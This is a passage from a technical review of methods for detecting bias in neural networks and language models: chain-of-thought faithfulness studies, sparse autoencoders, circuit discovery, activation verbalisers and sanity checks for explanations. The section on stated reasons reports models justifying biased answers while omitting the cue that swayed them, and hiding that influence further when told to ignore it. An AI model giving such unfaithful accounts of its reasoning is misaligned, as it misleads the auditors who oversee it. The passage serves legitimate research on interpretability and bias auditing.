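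Cropping can't separate a face from its gender, though. In CelebA, no concept had a correlation above 0.4 with gender, and the average for the concepts ranked as biases was about 0.16. Vitry and colleagues suggest that patches of a single size are poorly suited to such a high-level attribute, and that the small number of blond people may have worsened the results. In these tests, matrix factorisation found the background, which a heatmap could also have located, but it largely failed to isolate gender, as a heatmap would. An auditor would still have to suspect gender bias first and collect examples for a concept vector. Sparse autoencoders, used mainly on language models, search for many more features.

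## Explaining the decisions of language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 decisions. An auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application has to choose which of these decisions to explain. A natural choice is the token that gives the verdict. The quantity to attribute is then the score of "reject" minus the score of "approve".

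Attributing a language model's decision to the tokens that precede it can hide a bias. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and everything they write becomes input for the tokens that follow. Suppose a loan applicant's name makes a model more likely to write that the applicant's debt is too high. An attribution of the decision may then assign most of the influence to that sentence and hardly any to the name.

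A language model's written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, is also an explanation, of a kind that image classifiers and ordinary credit models don't provide. If the stated reasons were faithful, an auditor could find a bias by reading them.

### Whether models mention what swayed them

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was correct. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. The researchers also used questions from BBQ, a benchmark designed to elicit social stereotypes. Each question describes two people who differ in an attribute such as race or age, and asks something that the description doesn't settle. *Explanation Fairness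 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models frequently justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the attribute that had influenced them.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Matton and colleagues (2025). GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse from candidate A, a 54-year-old man, and candidate B, a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, this fell to 30%. The model cited skills in more than 80% of its explanations and age in more than 60%, but never gender. In one explanation it credited B's problem-solving skills, and in another, after the swap, A's age and experience.

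Most later tests also plant a hint, so that researchers know what changed the answer. They run each question with and without the hint, keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 such switches. The table compares the results with those of Luo and colleagues and with figures Young cites from an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025).

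| Study | Model | Swayed answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | 12 models | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 12.0% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show that the measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the test. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Even for the same 10,276 answers, one automatic judge put the overall rate at 69.7% and another at 82.6%.

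Comparisons within Young's study are more informative. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An auditor therefore needs access to the reasoning trace, since the final answer often omits an influence that the trace records.

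Luo and colleagues also told their two models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. Among the answers that the hint still changed, the rate of acknowledgment fell to 1.9% for Qwen and 0% for Gemma. An instruction meant to reduce a bias can therefore make the remaining bias harder to see.

### Biases that nobody planted

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes that critics consider planted cues artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked instead for biases that models already have. Their procedure is automatic and uses only the models' outputs:

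1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many inputs, one with the attribute and one without.
3. The model under test decides both versions. A statistical test compares how often only the first version succeeds with how often only the second does, and allows for the number of attributes tested.
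4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If more than 30% of these cases cite the attribute as a reason, the procedure discards it, because the model is open about using it.

The study applied this procedure to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it described a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. The procedure also found biases that a standard audit might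 not test for, such as two models' preference for loan applications written in a formal tone.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to apply certain biases secretly and others openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. But it can test only attributes that the first model proposes, and an edited application may differ from the original in more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

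This study weakens the claim that diagnosis needs explanation. It swapped attributes and found biases that nobody had specified in advance, and it used the models' stated reasons only to check what those reasons left out. Instead of explaining decisions, it had a language model guess from the inputs alone what might matter, so it could still miss a cue that doesn't look relevant to a reader.

Looking for prejudiced statements in a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect bias in its output. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was below 0.6 in most cases.

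### Evidence that stated reasons are still useful

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is

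gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. But this example was not typical. In the income task, changing education made misleading explanations about 40% more common, while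 changing sex, race or age did not make them more common.

Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a hint had changed the answer, and the gains were −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B. On BBQ questions, the gains for three models were between 0.01 and 0.10. The comparison with Mayne and colleagues' results is rough because many of their models were larger, but it suggests that stated reasons are least useful for the questions that matter most in a bias audit.

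Researchers are also trying to make stated reasons more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning a change to the prompt if and only if the change altered its decision. Without changing the model, Luo and colleagues delete from the question everything that the model did not credit in its explanation, then ask again. On BBQ questions, this reduced the number of influential but unmentioned concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did not reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different concepts each time it answered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes a further difficulty, which is that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision.

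### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor who doesn't trust the stated reasons can attribute the verdict to features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of concept directions at once, without labelled examples. It is a separate network that takes the activations h of one layer, turns them into a much longer list of feature activations z, and then tries to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)
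ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the version used by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one token. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the layer has units.

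Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The activation (1.2,1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals 2 times the third. The activity penalty is 2.8α for the pair and 2α for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. This is how an autoencoder can separate more concepts than the layer has units. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too small. With α = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activation is 1.9 instead of 2.

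Many features are meaningful to people, although the loss does not require this. Crowdworkers rated the features in Marks and colleagues' study as significantly more interpretable than single units. Someone still has to name each feature, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict when a feature is active but describe only something correlated with what the feature does. For example, a feature labelled "nursing" might actually respond to women's names.

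### The indirect effect of a feature

To measure a feature's influence on the verdict, researchers take an output measure m, run the model on an input x_clean, and replace the feature's activation a with the value it has on a contrasting input x_patch. The resulting change in m is the feature's indirect effect:

IE = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Consider the biographies "She treats patients" and "He treats patients", and let m be the log probability of "nurse" minus that of "surgeon". Suppose that a feature for female pronouns has an activation of 1.5 in the first biography and 0 in the second, and that m rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2, then stays constant. Setting the activation to 0 in the first biography lowers m by 1.5, so the indirect effect is −1.5.

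Doing this for thousands of features takes one run of the model for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated IE = (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

In the example, this is 1 × (0 − 1.5) = −1.5, which is exact. But if the feature's activation in the first biography is 3, m has saturated, so the slope there is 0 and the estimate is 0, while the true effect is −2. As with integrated gradients, the solution is to average the slope between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points starting at 0, seven lie on the sloping part, so the estimate is 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, and used the ten-point version.

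An auditor would think to write the second biography only if they already suspected that gender affects the decision. Without a contrasting input, Marks and colleagues set a_patch to 0 to measure the effect of switching the feature off. They can then rank the features by effect and read the texts that activate the top ones, without suspecting a particular bias beforehand. This is how they found the gender features they deleted from an occupation classifier.

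### Circuits and attribution graphs

Features in one layer act partly through features in later layers. A circuit is a graph of these connections. Marks and colleagues keep the features whose indirect effects exceed a threshold, estimate the effect of each connection between them in a similar way, and average the results over many inputs. They also include error nodes for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

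To find out how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C explains, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ means that everything is set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of its performance, while a circuit of ordinary units needed about 1,500 to explain half. In one circuit, for sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the phrase, where the model needs that information. The researchers limited this circuit to 86 nodes to make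 labelling by hand manageable, and its faithfulness was only 0.21. A circuit small enough for a person to read may therefore leave out most of what the model does.

Such a circuit summarises a task over many prompts. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model responds to a single prompt. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed that a feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An auditor could test a hiring decision in the same way, by replacing a feature for a woman's name with one for a man's.

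To build the graph, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that replaces parts of the model with components that are easier to read. The graph therefore mainly describes the substitute. The Dallas test partly makes up for this because the original model gave the answer "Sacramento", but the features that the researchers manipulated belonged to the substitute. Each graph also took a lot of human work, so the method is better suited to examining a few puzzling decisions than to screening thousands.

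### Finding circuits by regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many texts, records the feature activations, and uses regression to predict those in a later layer from those in an earlier one. If the matrix Z_i holds the features of the earlier layer and Z_j those of the later one, it finds the weights A that minimise

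‖Z_j − Aᵀ·Z_i‖² + λ·Σ |A|

The penalty sets most of the regression's weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the circuit's connections. A similar regression from the features to a classifier's output shows which features predict the classifier's decisions. The method needs no backward passes.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using ordinary units instead of autoencoder features. The structural error counts the connections that a method wrongly adds or leaves out.

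| Method | Mean structural error | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Attribution patching with averaged slopes | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as the best intervention-based method and took a third of the time. It ranked autoencoder features for an occupation classifier built on a 9-billion-parameter model in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for Marks and colleagues' method.

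Regression finds correlations, so CircuitLasso can connect two features even if neither affects the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for words ending in "-self" with one for hunger and thirst, probably because such words often appeared together in the texts. It could connect a feature for women's names with one for nursing for the same reason. An auditor can use CircuitLasso to quickly choose which features to test by intervention, but a connection it finds is not enough to establish that a model uses gender.

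### Missing, split and mixed features

An auditor can find a bias only among the features that the autoencoder has learned. In Marks and colleagues' model, the autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. These percentages understate the problem, because removing this unreconstructed part from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. The autoencoder's set of features may also have unpredictable gaps, so the absence of a gender feature doesn't show that the model doesn't use gender.

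A dictionary that covers a concept may still divide it among several features. Yin and colleagues' circuits for GPT-2 include one feature that responds to several words ending in "-self" and another, in the next layer, that responds only to "himself". If a dictionary has separate features for "she", "her", "Mrs" and women's first names, a total effect of 2 might consist of ten effects of 0.2, none of which would appear in a circuit with a threshold of 0.5. Another GPT-2 feature does the opposite, combining concepts that were separate in the layer below. Deleting such a feature would remove more than the bias.

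Simpler supervised methods can work as well or better when labels are available. Yin and colleagues compared ways of removing gender from occupation classifiers, including a probe that uses a small number of autoencoder features. On a model with 2 billion parameters, worst-group accuracy was 87.5% with the probe, but 43.7% after deleting the features found by Marks and colleagues' method and 50.5% after deleting those found by CircuitLasso. Retraining the classifier after the deletions raised both figures above 92%. On a model with 70 million parameters, the deletions did slightly better than the probe even without retraining. The main reason to use autoencoders is therefore to find cues that nobody has labelled.

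### Describing activations in words

The newest methods train a language model to describe activations in words, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret thousands of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains the activations in place of certain tokens, followed by a question. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what words came before or what instructions the other model had received. An auditor could ask whether a hiring model represents an applicant as a woman.

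An oracle's answer may, however, be based only on the text encoded in the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such methods with a language model given only the original text, and the text-only model did as well or better on a set of standard tests. If an applicant's name is "Maria", for example, a reader can infer a gender from the text, so the oracle's answer adds little. A negative answer does not rule a concept out either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

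In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't depend on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from the description alone. Together they minimise

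‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context, even if the auditor never asked about it.

In one case, an explanation led researchers to an unsuspected cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The explanation suggested that the model had inferred from slight, irrelevant cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

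The descriptions also contain many false statements about the model's input text. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then confirm by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation well and still be wrong about what the activation does. If the verbaliser always wrote "tired" for activations that represent a woman, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't rule this out. They started training from ordinary summaries and penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. They also checked for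 hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

They also tested causal influence. While Claude was writing a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but not that they show the description correctly identifies what the model represents. Likewise, a description that mentions an applicant's gender does not show that gender affects the decision.

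Different verbalisers can also describe the same activation quite differently. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a natural language autoencoder's descriptions and an activation oracle's answers shared only a minority of their concepts. The autoencoder's descriptions helped monitors pick out the true account of an activation somewhat better than the oracle's answers did.

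## Checking that an explanation describes the model

When two methods explain the same decision differently, an auditor usually can't check them against the right answer, because nobody knows exactly why the network decided as it did. Researchers have therefore developed indirect checks, most of which can show that an explanation is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

### Randomising the weights

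One quick check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the explanation stays the same, it was not describing what the trained network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised image networks one layer after another, starting at the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of properly trained networks.

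Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed as the weights became random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network. Such a heatmap can look convincing simply because it traces the object.

The small X-ray network shows what can happen. Its output weights are 1 for h1 and −1 for h2. Suppose that randomising them gives −2 and 1. At the input (1,1) the tag now lowers the score, from −2 to −5. The attributions for the lesion and the tag are:

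| Method | Trained network | Random output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | (0.67, 1.33) | (−1.67, −3.33) |

Guided Backpropagation produces the same attributions for both networks, although the tag has opposite effects in them. The gradient passes the test but did not highlight the tag in the trained network, so passing is not enough to show that an explanation describes the model. Integrated gradients change sign, but the tag still receives twice as much attribution as the lesion, so a heatmap of absolute values, scaled to a fixed maximum, would look the same for both networks. Adebayo and colleagues observed something similar in photographs. The bird in one picture remained visible in the integrated gradients after they had randomised many layers, even though the correlation between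 the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

### The dispute over the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two objections to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. The first is that noisy heatmaps score well. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

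The other objection is that randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact, and these determine which information reaches the output. Both hidden units in the small network respond only to the sum x1 + 2·x2, so whatever the output weights are, the output's slope is twice as large for the tag as for the lesion. A faithful explanation should show this. In a large image network with connections that bypass some layers, Binder and colleagues randomised single layers and found that the class scores remained correlated with the original ones. They concluded that the test can show whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

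The choice of task can also affect whether the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks differ. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) noted that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may produce a heatmap that highlights it. When they used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps of trained and untrained networks differed clearly.

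Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test by measuring how much more disordered an explanation becomes when all the weights are random:

score = [ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result. All ten methods tested changed to some degree, and none was best on every task. In some settings, random attributions ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or a version of relevance propagation, so even the repaired test is a poor way to choose between methods.

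An auditor still has to decide how much an explanation must change when the model's weights are randomised. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of weather models, offers a sensible standard. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and measures how similar the random models' explanations are to one another. The trained model's explanation should be less similar to the random models' explanations than those are to one another. Integrated gradients met this standard.

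### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Comparing a trained model with a randomly weighted one is also a useful check on features inside language models. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with up to 7 billion parameters, some of them with random weights. A language model then labelled each feature and used the label to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for features from the random transformers as for features from the trained ones.

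This happens because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. Features in the random transformers tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in trained transformers became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A clearly labelled feature for the word "she" is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about gender.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They either fixed some of its components at random values or kept its feature directions close to random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The directions kept close to their starting points could still turn by up to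 37 degrees, so the autoencoders with that constraint could still learn a good deal.

*SAEBench* (2025) found larger differences on tests that use labelled data. Autoencoders from a trained model with a billion parameters did significantly better than those from one with random weights on most of these tests, including one that removes spurious correlations from profession classifiers. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the effects of manipulating a feature than to how readable its label is.

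### Deleting and restoring inputs

A second kind of check keeps the trained model and changes the input. The deletion test, which Achtibat and colleagues used on transformers, removes the highest-ranked inputs first and records how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, which should raise the score quickly. For text, researchers often use two related measures, where r is the set of top-ranked words:

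comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the small network at (1,1), ranking the tag first gives a comprehensiveness of 2 − 1 = 1 and a sufficiency of 2 − 2 = 0, while ranking the lesion first gives 0 and 1. Explanations that put the tag first therefore score better on both measures. But both measures use only the ranking, so attributions of (0,1) and (0.67,1.33) get the same scores, although only the second attributes any of the output to the lesion.

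Deletion tests can contradict the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This may be because blurring an object's outline lowers the score in almost any competent network, so a method that traces outlines does well even if it reveals little about the particular network. An auditor looking for a cue in the background should be wary of a good deletion-test result on ordinary photographs.

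Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, so missingness bias can distort the test as it distorts occlusion or LIME. Blurring reduces the problem because it preserves the colours, but Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different replacements give different measurements.

One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the top-ranked parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. If accuracy drops sharply, those parts were informative. The best-known version of this approach is ROAR (remove and retrain). Sridhar and colleagues describe the approach as effective but say it requires a lot of computation. It is also impossible when the auditor can't modify the model.

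A more serious drawback of retraining for diagnosing bias is that it tests a different model. Suppose an auditor deletes the hospital tag from every X-ray and retrains the small network. The new network can learn to use the lesion instead, so its accuracy may not fall. The tag would then seem unimportant, even though the original network depended on it. Retraining measures whether the data contain other evidence for the label. A spurious cue usually substitutes for real evidence, so this test tends to understate its importance.

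### Models with known reasons

A more direct check is to build a model whose reasons are known and see whether the explanation method finds them. Yona and Greenfeld paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps highlighted the relevant photograph, while those from an untrained network highlighted both. In another test, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy, and the heatmaps highlighted the right object for each. These results rest on example images rather than a numerical score. The network for paired photographs was also only 77% accurate, so it may not always have used the right object.

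Each sentence in GECO, a text dataset, has a male and a female version that differ only in their gendered words, so a classifier that tells the versions apart must be using those words. An explanation that highlights other words is wrong, unless those words act as suppressor variables.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If real activations behave similarly, sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss features for rare cues.

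An auditor can apply this check to their own case by training a copy of the model on data with a planted cue. The cue should resemble the suspected one, because a method that finds a hospital tag in the corner of an image may still miss a difference in brightness. If the method finds the planted cue, a negative result on the real model becomes more informative. The method may still fail on the real model, which may combine the cue with other evidence in a more complicated way.

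### Comparing methods

An auditor can run several explanation methods on the same decision without a special model or data. Their disagreement can be measured by the correlation between their rankings of the inputs, or by how often they rank the same input first. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. But it may also come from a method's tendency to rank certain words or positions in the text higher.

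In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such habits in two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. They trained ten copies of each on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so the models had nothing to learn and no token or position should have stood out. They then used six attribution methods to explain the models' decisions on 1,000 new sequences, and recorded which token each method ranked highest.

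They measured position preference as the distance between the distribution of these top-ranked positions and an even spread. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Divergence is a method's average distance from the other five. For the strings of full stops and commas, the results were:

| Method | BERT: preference | BERT: divergence | ModernBERT: preference | ModernBERT: divergence |
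|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (a version for text) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The gradient had by far the strongest preference and also differed most from the other methods. In all six combinations of three datasets and two models, the method that differed most from the others had the strongest position preference. The same was true of lexical preferences (those for particular tokens) in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation that differs from all the others is more likely to be unreliable.

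The table also shows the limits of this rule. The second most divergent method was integrated gradients for BERT and LIME for ModernBERT, and each had the weakest position preference for its model. If most methods share a preference, a method without it will stand out, so a majority vote among methods could reinforce an error. Some of the preferences may also come from the models, since a network trained on random labels may really give more weight to the first token.

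On average, ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third, but stronger lexical preferences on all three. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't reveal the gradient's preferences. On one dataset, both scores were close to 0 for every method, because removing a token makes little difference to a model that has learned nothing.

Kamp and colleagues then used real sentences. Each text combined three sentences that all stated a cause, or three that did not, and the models told the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. Every set of three sentences appeared in all six orders, so an unbiased method should have chosen each position equally often. The attributions for BERT favoured the last sentence. For texts that stated causes, integrated gradients showed the strongest positional preference on BERT and SHAP showed the strongest on ModernBERT,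 so discarding the gradient in advance would not have solved the problem.

An explanation method that tends to give high attributions to the first few tokens of a text could easily produce a false alarm in a bias audit. A biography often starts with the person's name, so the method would give the name a high attribution even if the classifier ignored it. Moving the name to another sentence and repeating the explanation would help to show whether the high attribution depends on the name or on its position.

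### What attributions cannot tell

Some questions cannot be answered from an attribution, however carefully it is computed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n), input i gets the same attribution as it would if f_i were the whole model.

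SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Together, these properties completely determine the attribution for a model that is such a sum:

φ_i = f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(X_i)]

Here X is drawn from the baseline. The formula contains the function's value at the actual input and its average over the baseline, but nothing about how the function behaves close to the input. Consider four credit models that use only income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1:

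| How the score depends on income | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| Rises until 0.8, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the score |
| Falls to −0.5 at 0.5, then rises | 0 | 0 | 0 | Raises the score |

Income has the same attribution in the first three models, but earning a little more would help an applicant in one, hurt them in another and make no difference in the third. In the fourth, income has an attribution of 0 although the score depends on it.

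Bilodeau and colleagues proved that examples like these exist for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value. They keep the function fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until its average over the baseline gives the desired attribution. The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to include the changed functions, which is true of moderately sized neural networks but not of linear models.

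Now suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour, such as reacting to small changes in income. Sensitivity is the rate at which the auditor detects the behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is the rate at which they correctly clear models that don't, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

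Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution does not improve on guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to changes of up to 10% of the input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because these questions concern small changes, but they were no better than guessing on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, and an auditor would normally ask about a whole region.

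The theorem is also less damaging for some bias audits. It applies to inputs such as age or income, but its proof relies on small changes to an input, so it doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as the hospital tag or a binary code for sex. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, and the baseline has the opposite value for a two-valued input, the attribution equals the effect of switching that input. The attribution can still mislead when inputs interact. In the small network, the lesion has a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing it doesn't change the score.

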